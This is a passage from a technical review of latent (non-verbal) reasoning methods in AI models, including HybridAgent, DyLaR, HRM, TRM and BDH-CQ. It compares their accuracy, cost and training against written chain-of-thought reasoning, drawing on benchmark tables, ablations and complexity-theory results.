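For the 14-billion-parameter model, MATH-500 accuracy was 62.4%, 73.8% and 84.2% after the three rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions gave 83.8%.

The third round avoids generating hundreds of latent steps one at a time, much like Wang and colleagues' parallel passes. But the vectors in the second reading still come from a first reading of correct words. During use, each latent vector depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up in a way that training only partly reproduces.

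### Reinforcement learning

In the second stage, HybridRL, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. It gets a reward for a correct answer, a penalty for invalid formatting and a bonus of 0.1 for using both search and Python. This stage uses GRPO, a common method that reinforces attempts scoring above the average for their problem.

GRPO needs the probability of each choice the model made, but latent steps involve no random choice because the model always produces the same latent vectors from the same preceding text. Zou and colleagues therefore compute the update from the written tokens alone. They store each attempt's latent vectors, replay them unchanged during the update, and keep HybridLink fixed.

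Training can still change the latent steps, because the same weights produce both the latent vectors and the text. But it never compares how well two different latent vectors work in the same context. Butt and colleagues added noise to soft tokens to make such comparisons possible.

### Accuracy against matched text models

The text models in the table used the same base models and training solutions, and were trained with GRPO on the same problems. Scores are percentages. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that require combining several facts. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert academic knowledge, and the last four rows cover web research tasks.

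| Benchmark | 4B text | 4B hybrid | 8B text | 8B hybrid | 14B text | 14B hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 43.3 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| MATH-500 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.9 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 48.0 | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| MedQA | – | – | 74.3 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| MuSiQue | – | – | 27.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
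| GAIA | – | – | 32.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 52.4 |
| HLE | – | – | 7.8 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| WebWalker | – | – | 30.0 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 49.5 |
| SealQA, Seal-0 | – | – | 15.3 | 22.5 | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| SealQA, Seal-Hard | – | – | 23.6 | 35.8 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | – | – | 17.3 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 21.7 |

HybridAgent scores higher in all 28 comparisons. Its lead over ARPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for tool use, is usually smaller than its lead over the other text method. Its nine leads over the better text method on the three mathematics tests range from 0.4 to 3.9 points. The paper gives an average 95% interval of ±0.038 for HybridAgent's mathematics scores, which presumably means 3.8 points. If so, only one of the nine leads exceeds it. The paper gives no intervals for the text models.

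The leads on search tasks are more convincing. At 8 billion parameters, HybridAgent beats ARPO by 10.5 points on WebWalker and 9.8 on Seal-Hard. The interval for these tasks is about 1.7 points, but it seems to cover variation between runs and not the choice of questions, and some of the tests are small. On GAIA, the scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 103. If the set has 103 questions, the 4.9-point lead over ARPO is five questions, and the table probably shows a single run, not an average of the five runs that Zou and colleagues describe.

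The bonus for using both tools could also explain HybridAgent's lead on GAIA. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter HybridAgent scored 38.8%, the same as ARPO. The paper doesn't specify whether the text models got the same bonus. On WebWalker, removing the bonus lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so it can't explain the lead there.

At 8 and 14 billion parameters, hybrid and text models scored within 1.7 points of each other on the mathematics tests after supervised training alone. Most of the accuracy advantage appears only after reinforcement learning.

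Zou and colleagues also compare HybridAgent with much larger commercial and open models. The 14-billion-parameter version beats Kimi K3 on GAIA, 52.4% to 41.7%, but scores about half as high on HLE, 16.0% to 31.4%. The paper doesn't specify which tools the larger models had. The larger models' low WebWalker scores, between 4.3% and 16.5%, suggest they may have had no web search, which would make the comparison unfair.

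### What the vectors add to the words

Zou and colleagues interfered with the latent steps on MATH-500:

| Change | 8B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Replace each vector with the closest word's embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Prevent latent mode, so the model writes everything | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Shuffle the vectors within each passage | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| End each passage after one step | 72.2 | 75.0 |
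| Replace every vector with an average one | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Use vectors from a different problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |

HybridAgent clearly uses its latent steps, unlike Coconut on the logic puzzles. Giving it latent vectors from another problem hurts its performance much more than preventing latent mode, so the model seems to follow the wrong reasoning in those vectors.

The most useful test for comparing vectors with text is to replace each latent vector with its closest word. This lowers the models' accuracy on MATH-500 by only one or two points, to 82.6% and 87.2%, almost the same as the text models trained with GRPO (82.0% and 87.4%). So on this benchmark, HybridAgent's latent passages work much like ordinary text, and the extra information a vector can carry adds little.

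That isn't surprising, since HybridSFT trains each latent vector to match the embedding of one word. Choosing low-entropy steps probably contributes too, because when the model is nearly certain of the next word, the vector has little else to represent.

Nobody has published the same test on the search tasks, where HybridAgent's lead is largest. Its vectors could matter more there, but the lead could also have simpler explanations. Latent passages involve no sampling, so they avoid the occasional bad word it produces. The 256-step limit also stops the model from rambling between tool calls.

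### Speed and cost

Each latent step takes a full pass through the model, as a written token does. It skips the output layer, but the rule for leaving latent mode compares the vector with the whole vocabulary, which takes about as much work. HybridAgent can therefore save compute only by taking fewer steps in total.

The hybrid agent takes fewer steps, but the paper's figures for the saving are inconsistent. The third column below shows how much the reduction in steps would save if every step used the same amount of compute.

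| Base model | Reduction in total steps | Implied saving | Reported saving in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35% | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |

Zou and colleagues estimated the reported savings by multiplying the number of steps by the operations per step, then assuming that an H100 processor costs $2.50 an hour and runs at 10% of its peak speed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the estimated cost is $98 per million questions instead of $359. This leaves out the cost of reading prompts, attention over long contexts and the tools themselves.

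The text model's 51.2 trillion operations per question correspond to about 6,400 tokens, at the usual two operations per parameter per token. But the step counts imply about 1,900 tokens, and the limit was 4,096 on all four benchmarks reported at this size. The compute estimate may come from a different set of questions. Until someone explains the difference, the 3.7 times figure is not reliable.

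The timing results fit the step counts better. HybridAgent ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the text models, and 2.1 times as fast overall. The researchers ran it on software they had modified, because standard systems can't alternate between latent and written steps over several tool calls.

The savings on mathematics look much smaller. Across 560 problems from MATH-500 and the two AIME contests, the 8-billion-parameter HybridAgent averaged 472 steps (302 written tokens and 170 latent steps), 21% fewer than the text model's 596 tokens. At 14 billion parameters, HybridAgent averaged 467 steps, 6% fewer than the text model's 497 tokens.

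### Switching when the model is uncertain

HybridAgent learned to use latent steps mainly for routine reasoning. DyLaR, a method from Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, does almost the opposite, and it works on existing models without training. At each step it calculates the entropy of the next-word probabilities:

- H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The model writes a word if H, the entropy of its next-word probabilities, is below a set threshold, and otherwise feeds a vector back as its next input. If three candidate words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, H is 0.39 nats. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H is 1.03. With an illustrative threshold of 0.7, the first step would be written and the second latent.

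DyLaR starts with a soft token, subtracts it from the hidden state, turns the remainder into a second soft token, and adds that to the first with a smaller weight. One or two rounds are enough. The resulting vector can lie outside the region that ordinary soft tokens cover, so it may preserve more of the hidden state.

These are averages over four question-answering tests, which mostly require factual knowledge:

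| Model | Written CoT | DyLaR | Average tokens, CoT | Average tokens, DyLaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 54.1 | 481 | 397 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 53.2 | 418 | 381 |

The baseline, an instruction-trained model prompted to reason step by step, averages exactly 512 tokens on HotpotQA with both models. This looks like a length limit, so some of its answers may have been cut off. DyLaR raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 8.9% to 18.0% while averaging 507 tokens, so finishing slightly sooner could account for part of the gain. Lv and colleagues estimate that the extra calculations add about 5% to inference time.

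SwiReasoning (Shi and colleagues, 2026) also needs no training. According to Liu and colleagues, it tracks whether entropy is rising or falling and switches whole blocks of reasoning between latent and written form. It runs on models that already reason well, so its natural baseline is long CoT, which is harder to beat than DyLaR's baseline.

*Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines latent and written reasoning at each step instead of switching between them. Its method, HRPO, samples a word at every step and uses a learned gate to mix information from the previous hidden state into that word's embedding. The mixture contains more of the hidden state as training progresses. HRPO learns entirely by reinforcement, without written solutions to imitate. A Paper Notes summary of the paper reports that HRPO beat GRPO and PPO, another standard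 reinforcement learning method, on knowledge and science tasks. Because HRPO always samples a word, ordinary reinforcement learning can compare different choices at every step, which it can't do inside HybridAgent's latent passages.

Zou and colleagues' latent baselines for HybridAgent were Coconut, Soft Thinking and SoftCoT, which uses a second model to produce the latent vectors. They did not test HybridAgent against DyLaR, SwiReasoning or HRPO.

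### A claim about accuracy or about cost?

HybridAgent has the broadest claim to beating written reasoning on accuracy, because it outscores text models with matched training on every benchmark. But those text models are far weaker than the best written reasoning available at their size. They average only 500 to 600 tokens on mathematics problems, while long-CoT models write thousands. Ouro's developers reported 66.7% on AIME 2025 for the standard Qwen3-8B, compared with 39.2% for HybridAgent at the same size. Qwen3-8B had far more training, so the gap isn't evidence that latent steps are harmful, but it does mean HybridAgent hasn't beaten long CoT.

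Cai and colleagues' feedback model is better evidence than HybridAgent that a latent channel improves accuracy in mathematics, because on hard problems it still outperformed a standard model trained with more compute. HybridAgent's leads in mathematics are mostly within the margin of error, and replacing its vectors with words removes much of its advantage on MATH-500.

HybridAgent took fewer steps than the text models at every model size, but the size of the reduction is less certain because no text model in the comparison was rewarded for brevity. Zou and colleagues have released their code, though nobody appears to have reproduced their results independently. The most useful experiment would train a text model on the same marked solutions, with the same reinforcement learning and the same 256-step limit. In the marked passages, this model would write the most likely word at each step instead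 of feeding back a vector. If it matched HybridAgent on the search tasks, the gains would come from how the system organizes its reasoning, and latent vectors would be unnecessary.

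## HRM, TRM and BDH-CQ: small puzzle solvers that reason without words

HybridAgent, Coconut and Huginn are language models, but the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence, produces only grids of symbols, such as a completed Sudoku. It has 27 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2. People often cite it as proof that latent reasoning beats CoT, because it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus on which DeepSeek-R1 scored zero. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) encouraged this view by calling CoT "a crutch".

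HRM reads a whole puzzle and predicts every cell of the answer at once. Each HRM model starts from random weights and trains on one kind of puzzle, so a model trained on Sudoku can't solve a maze. None of the models can follow written instructions.

### Refining a draft

HRM keeps two hidden states for every cell, a fast one (L) and a slow one (H). With x as the embedded puzzle, one cycle is:

- L ← f_L(L + H + x), twice
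- H ← f_H(L + H), once

Both f_L and f_H are four-layer transformers. After two cycles, or 24 layers, HRM decodes H into a complete grid. It can then start another round from the resulting states, and sixteen rounds add up to 384 layers.

Training updates HRM's weights after every round, using a loss that compares the current grid with the correct one. The next round starts from the states where the previous one ended, but backpropagation doesn't cross between rounds, so the model learns to improve whatever answer a round starts with.

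HRM needs only puzzles and their answers, while Coconut and CODI also need written solutions. Answers are enough because a puzzle with one correct grid supplies a target for every round. Ge and Liao (2026) point out in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* that it is less obvious how this would work for ordinary text, which has no single correct state to approach.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simpler version. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, argued that H is just the current draft of the answer and L is a scratchpad, and renamed them y and z. A single two-layer network f updates both:

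- z ← f(x + y + z), six times
- y ← f(y + z), once

TRM repeats this three times per round, which adds up to 42 layers, and runs up to 16 rounds. The full model solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus. Without a separate y, it solved 71.9%, presumably because z then had to store the draft as well. Splitting z into several states lowered the score to 77.6%. A four-layer network with half as many updates scored 79.5%, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit with only 1,000 training puzzles.

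The most important change was to backpropagation. HRM sends the error signal back through only the last update of each state, on the assumption that the states have settled by then. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they generally haven't. Backpropagating through all seven updates in the last repetition raised TRM's score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

### Scores beside the language models of early 2025

Both systems learned Sudoku-Extreme from 1,000 puzzles. A good conventional solver has to guess and backtrack about 22 times on a typical puzzle in this set. The Maze-Hard task is to find the shortest path, more than 110 steps long, through a 30 × 30 maze. In both tests, an answer counts only if the whole grid is right.

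ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the system has two attempts to apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper gives these scores, in percent. The ARC scores for HRM and TRM are for the public evaluation tasks.

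| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4, thinking | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
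| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The baseline is an ordinary transformer trained on the same examples as HRM, without chain of thought. It solved none of the Sudokus or mazes, so HRM's repeated computation matters on those puzzles.

The comparison with CoT is much less fair. HRM and TRM trained on exactly the type of puzzle they were tested on, with about a thousand rearranged versions of each Sudoku. The language models had no such training and received the puzzles through a commercial interface. Neither paper includes a model that trained on the same puzzles and wrote out its search. Language models can also write programs, and a conventional program can solve both kinds of puzzle.

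Wang and colleagues also understate how much data HRM needs. In their introduction, they say it reaches "near-perfect accuracy" on Sudoku with 1,000 training examples, but that result comes from training on 3.8 million puzzles, and HRM scores 55% when trained on 1,000.

Even in 2025, the small models outscored only some language models on ARC-AGI-1. Grok 4 scored 22 points higher than TRM, and a custom system built on Grok 4 reached 79.6%.

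### What ARC Prize found when it took HRM apart

The ARC Prize Foundation ran HRM on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where it scored 32%, and on 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where it scored 2%. It then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public tasks. The results are in ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
| --- | --- |
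| Two rounds of refinement instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight rounds instead of one | About twice as high |
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules, refinement kept | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Training on only the 400 evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
| 30 altered copies instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

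HRM's two-speed hierarchy contributes very little. HRM had a small lead over the ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, but some of that lead may come from the extra compute HRM used per round. Ge and Liao describe a similar result on Sudoku, where eight layers in a single repeated block did about as well as HRM's two groups of four.

On ARC, refinement helps HRM a great deal, but more during training than at test time. ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 rounds of refinement and tested it with only one. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round, and further rounds at test time added less. Much of what HRM learns about ARC through refinement is therefore stored in its weights, and it can use this without a long latent computation. Wang and colleagues found that more rounds at test time helped on Sudoku but hardly at all on ARC.

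HRM sees a task's examples one at a time, whereas a person or a language model learns a new task by looking at them together. Each training item is one input grid plus an identifier for the task and the way it was altered (rotated or recoloured, for example), and HRM has to learn which transformation goes with each identifier. It can't attempt a task whose identifier was missing from training, so Wang and colleagues put the example pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks into the training set and held back only the test answers.

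ARC Prize doesn't regard this as leakage, and the 32% on hidden tasks shows that HRM had not simply overfitted to the public ones. But adding 560 other tasks to the training set raised the score only from 31% to 41%. Most of HRM's result comes from training on examples of the test tasks. A language model gets those examples in its prompt and has to find the rule without training on them.

The altered copies give HRM more training data. At test time, HRM also solves many altered versions of each puzzle, reverses the alterations and takes a vote among the answers. The extra training data mattered more than the vote.

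TRM also uses identifiers and voting. Its ablations were on Sudoku, so they don't show what drives its ARC score. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, considered it unclear how much of that score came from the architecture and how much from test-time compute or task-specific information.

### BDH-CQ: learning the rule from the examples

BDH-CQ, which the AI company Pathway published in August 2026, doesn't need to train on the tasks it will face. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, describe a 150-million-parameter model that reads a task's examples into a memory S, then refines a workspace H:

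- Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ), for each example Dₜ
- H₀ = E(x, S_K), where x is the new grid and K is the number of examples
- Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S_K), repeated R times
- answer = G(H_R)

The weights stay fixed throughout, so this is much closer to what a language model does with examples in its prompt. BDH-CQ is still a specialist, as Pathway acknowledges. Pathway trained it on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, several public collections of similar puzzles and some private ones. The company keeps the exact update rules and sizes secret, so nobody outside it can rebuild the model.

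BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks within two attempts, or 29.5% (95% interval 25% to 34%). Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University got the same score without access to the weights, although they are co-authors of the paper. In a version with adjustable effort, the lowest setting cost 22% less than the highest, and accuracy rose with effort from 21% to 27% and then 29.5%. This increase is fairly good evidence that the latent computation contributes to the score.

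Engdahl and colleagues also tested BDH-CQ on new puzzles they made after training had finished. In one type, the model had to sort coloured bars by height, given examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars but got only 8 of 24 right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate test with eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model made no errors in 96 tries at learning new colour substitutions, but it solved only 57% of the tasks in which a marker showed which of two rules to apply.

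It also sometimes applies a rule inconsistently. On ConceptARC, a related set with three test grids per task, it solved only one or two of the three grids in 52 of 160 tasks. A system that had found the right rule should usually solve all three.

Engdahl and colleagues say the next step is to try the design on harder puzzles, mathematics and language. They report that models from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters scale much as transformers do, but give no figures. They also cite HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter language model that borrows HRM's hierarchy. HRM-Text shows that the architecture can handle text, but we can't tell from HRM's puzzle scores how well its latent reasoning would replace a written CoT.

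### Accuracy, size and cost

Claims that these systems beat CoT may be about accuracy, accuracy per parameter or cost per puzzle, and the evidence for each is very different.

The accuracy claim is out of date on ARC. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. AnotherWrapper, a benchmark-tracking site, lists GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Papers on puzzle solvers have been slow to include such results. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) still uses DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 to show that CoT models struggle on both versions. The zeros on Sudoku and mazes also come from early-2025 models, and current models might do much better.

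The claim about parameters is stronger. TRM has about 1/96,000 as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and beat it on all four tests. On ARC, though, the published count of 7 million can't include the vector of 512 numbers that TRM learns for every altered copy of every task. With 960 tasks and 1,000 copies of each, these vectors add roughly 490 million numbers. TRM is still far smaller than DeepSeek-R1 when they are counted. But we should expect a specialist to need fewer parameters, because a language model also uses its parameters to store facts, languages and programming skills that none of these puzzles require.

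Cost is the claim Pathway makes for BDH-CQ, and the published figures don't all measure the same thing:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Tasks | Cost per task | What the cost covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | 32% | Hidden | $1.48 | Computer time for training and answering |
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | Public | $0.00070 | Computer time for answering |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | Hidden | about $0.008 | Price to customers, after an 80% cut |
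| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Hidden | $0.52 | Price to customers |

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the $0.52 figure in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. HRM costs more per task than Gemini 3.1 Pro because it has to train on the tasks before it can answer, and it solves about a third as many. ARC Prize's figure for TRM is higher still, at $1.76. Neither model is evidence that latent reasoning makes ARC puzzles cheaper to solve.

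BDH-CQ's cost figure is based on 0.85 seconds on an H200 graphics processor rented at $3 an hour. It excludes training, as well as the overheads and profit that a commercial price normally covers. The public tasks may also be easier than the hidden ones, because HRM scored nine points higher on them and ARC Prize never matched the two ARC-AGI-1 sets for difficulty.

The paper's cost figures are also inconsistent. In another section, the standard setting solves the same 118 tasks at $0.00265 each, almost four times the $0.00070 figure, and a minimum setting solves 111 at $0.00088. Engdahl and colleagues don't explain the difference. Pathway advertises the comparison based on $0.00070, which makes BDH-CQ about an eleventh the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna. It costs about a third as much as Luna if the $0.00265 figure is used instead.

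BDH-CQ probably costs less per puzzle than any language model with a similar score, but how much less is uncertain. Luna, the OpenAI model it is compared with, is one of the company's small models and was run at its low effort setting, although the headline of Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* calls it "a leading OpenAI model". Gemini 3.1 Pro costs roughly 200 to 740 times as much per task as BDH-CQ and solves more than three times as many tasks. Nobody has shown whether BDH-CQ's method can reach 98%, or what that would cost.

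## Why the results differ by task, training cost and data

Latent reasoning has done best on puzzles and graph search. In very small models, it roughly matches short written solutions on grade-school arithmetic. On competition mathematics, it falls far behind written reasoning unless the model also writes out steps. These differences could come from the tasks, the cost of training latent steps, or a shortage of examples to train them on.

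### Parallel problems and random ones

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025; ICML 2026) compares what different models can compute in a given number of steps. The chain-of-thought model writes tokens, while the latent models either feed back hidden states, as Coconut does, or loop their layers over the whole input.

The expression (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) + (5 + 6) × (7 + 8) takes seven operations. The four inner sums don't depend on one another, so they can be computed together, followed by the two products together and then the final sum, which makes three rounds. A written chain needs about seven steps because each token records one result, while a chain of vectors needs only three because each vector can hold several results at once. If the expression combined 1,024 numbers in pairs, the written chain would need about 1,023 steps and the chain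 of vectors 10.

The formal result uses the classes TCᵏ, the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with a depth that grows as (log n)ᵏ. When the number of reasoning steps grows at the same rate, latent models can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while CoT can't solve any outside TCᵏ⁻¹. If each class is larger than the one before, as most complexity theorists believe, some problems need fewer latent steps than CoT steps. CoT can still solve these problems with polynomially many steps.

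Counting steps understates the compute that latent models use. Their vectors must be wide enough to hold all the parallel results, so the model grows with the problem, and a looped model reprocesses the whole input on every pass. Xu and Sato argue that the two approaches take similar time on modern hardware, but similar time doesn't mean equal total compute.

They also trained models on four parallel tasks. Accuracy is in percent:

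| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combine 64 permutations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Decide whether two points in a graph connect | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Count the edits that turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The permutation task is the cup-swapping problem again. A model can solve it in parallel, even though it looks serial, by merging neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements and then merging those. Sixty-four swaps take six rounds of merging, and the looped model's accuracy rose from chance with four loops to 100% with six. On the graph and string tasks, however, CoT with 64 steps was more accurate, although it was apparently tested on shorter strings. The experiments support the claim that latent reasoning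 needs fewer steps, but not that it gives better answers.

CoT has the advantage on approximate counting and sampling. Suppose an alarm has 40 switches and sounds when every switch in any one of several groups is on. The switches have about 1.1 trillion possible settings, too many to check, but a model can write out 1,000 random settings and test each one. If 300 of them sound the alarm, then about 330 billion of all the settings do. A refinement of this method works when settings that sound the alarm are rare. A related sampling problem is to colour a map at random so that every valid colouring is equally likely.

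CoT can use randomness while reasoning because it samples each token at random and feeds it back into the model. Xu and Sato define latent steps as deterministic, with randomness only in the output. They prove that if some counting problems have efficient randomized approximations but no efficient deterministic ones, CoT can approximate some counts that latent reasoning can't.

That assumption may be false. Many complexity theorists expect every efficient randomized algorithm to have an efficient deterministic equivalent, although perhaps a much slower one. If they are right, the separation disappears. Latent steps can also be random, since researchers have already added noise to soft tokens. The theorem therefore supports using randomness, which doesn't require reasoning in words.

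### Graph search, arithmetic and open-ended mathematics

The theory predicts that latent reasoning should need fewer steps on graph search. Coconut's win on ProsQA is weak evidence for this, because models that answered immediately did just as well. Accuracy on Xu and Sato's graph task rose steadily with the number of loops, which is better evidence.

Arithmetic problems differ in how much of the work can be done in parallel. Looped models do well on large expressions, which have many independent parts. In a GSM8K solution such as "10 ÷ 5 = 2; 2 × 2 = 4; 6 × 4 = 24", each result feeds the next, so there is nothing for latent steps to compute in parallel. The theory therefore predicts no advantage for latent reasoning on such problems. But it doesn't predict that latent methods do worse than CoT in larger models, as they do, because a looped transformer can in principle simulate CoT with one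 loop per written step. The deficit probably comes from training.

Neither theorem covers open-ended mathematics. Evaluating an expression means carrying out known operations, but most of the difficulty in a competition problem is finding the operations. A solver has to try approaches, check them and abandon some, and random choices help with that. Xu and Sato conclude that latent reasoning suits problems with efficient solutions and CoT suits more complex ones. This conclusion goes further than their proofs, but it fits the MATH-500 result, where CODI was less than half as accurate as written CoT.

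### Written examples and the lack of latent ones

A model may be unable to learn latent steps that its architecture could carry out. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, designed a looped transformer that can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Running L loops per token cuts both the number of written tokens and the context window by a factor of L. With four loops, 1,000 written tokens become 250, but next-token training then provides a target for only every fourth step.

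Zhou and Lu conjecture that this makes such computation hard to learn from pretraining alone, but they ran no experiments. In their proof, they set the weights by hand and assume that the cache already holds the input in the right arrangement.

Textbooks, forums and computer code contain a huge amount of reasoning in words, and *13 Arguments* points out that nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. A model trained on this text can already write plausible steps before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning only has to make the useful ones more common, whereas a latent model starts without the ability to produce plausible steps in vectors.

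In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug with only the final answers as targets. Latent steps gave no improvement over answering immediately, and most of the training signal reached only the first of the six steps. A curriculum like Coconut's recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that extra depth doesn't produce reasoning by itself, although GPT-2 is a very small model.

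Developers can distil latent steps from text, as CODI, SIM-CoT and MUX do. This largely solves the data problem for short arithmetic. Strong reasoning models can also write as many solutions as a developer wants, so the supply of text is not a limit.

Distillation tends to teach a latent model what its teacher already does in text, as HybridAgent's word-like vectors suggest. Chen and colleagues report that training a decoder to recover each written step preserved more information in the latent vectors than forcing them towards a fixed encoding of the text.

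HRM and the soft-token models from Butt and colleagues both learned without written solutions. However, HRM had complete answer grids as training targets, and the soft-token models could already reason in words.

### Reinforcement learning and sequential training

Latent steps can't be trained in parallel, which is a serious disadvantage in pretraining. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its own attempts one step at a time whether the steps are words or vectors. *13 Arguments* therefore argues that the growth of reinforcement learning makes latent models more likely. It estimates that AI companies until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training, and infers from xAI's announcement of Grok 4 that the two amounts were about equal for that model.

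Newer figures are consistent with this. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that later training used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of compute to "additional training and RL", which may include more pretraining on text. These figures come from one company and cover models built on existing base models, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin.

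Generating the attempts takes most of the training time. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65 to 72% of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements ranging from about 70% to more than 90%, with the highest figures for long outputs.

Text still has an advantage in the rest of the training step. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that once a written attempt exists, the model can process all its tokens in parallel to update the weights. An exact update for a latent chain has to go back through the chain one latent step at a time.

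As a rough illustration, suppose a run takes 100 hours, of which generation takes 70. If each backward step through a latent chain took twice as long as a forward step, the update would take 140 hours and the whole run about 210. Doubling the training time is a serious slowdown, but far smaller than the one caused by the thousands of extra sequential passes that exact feedback requires in pretraining.

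Developers can avoid even that computation by treating the stored vectors as fixed inputs during the update, as HybridAgent's training does. A latent method that needs fewer steps would also shorten generation, which now takes up the largest share of training time.

The growth of reinforcement learning weakens the argument from training cost. It weakens the argument from data much less, because reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and that ability comes from pretraining on text.

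### What a token discards

Choosing a token removes small errors. If noise lowers a model's probability for "408" from 0.90 to 0.87, a model that picks the most likely token still writes "408", and the next step receives exactly the same input. A fed-back vector would carry the noise along. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula for the expected squared error after M latent steps:

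- error = dσ² (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

Here d is the length of the vector, σ² is the noise added to each number at each step, and L is the factor by which a step multiplies existing errors. If L is 0.9, the total levels off at about five times the error from one step. If L is 1.1, the total reaches about 10 times that error after six steps and 900 million times after 100. Latent chains can therefore be stable if the model learns steps that shrink errors. Huginn seems to do this, since it reaches similar states from different starting noise.

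Tokens also give only limited protection against noise. The theorem covers only noise too small to change the chosen token. If the model writes "418" instead of "408", the mistake becomes part of the text and later steps may build on it. Even when the token is right, later positions can read the noisy hidden states from the cache.

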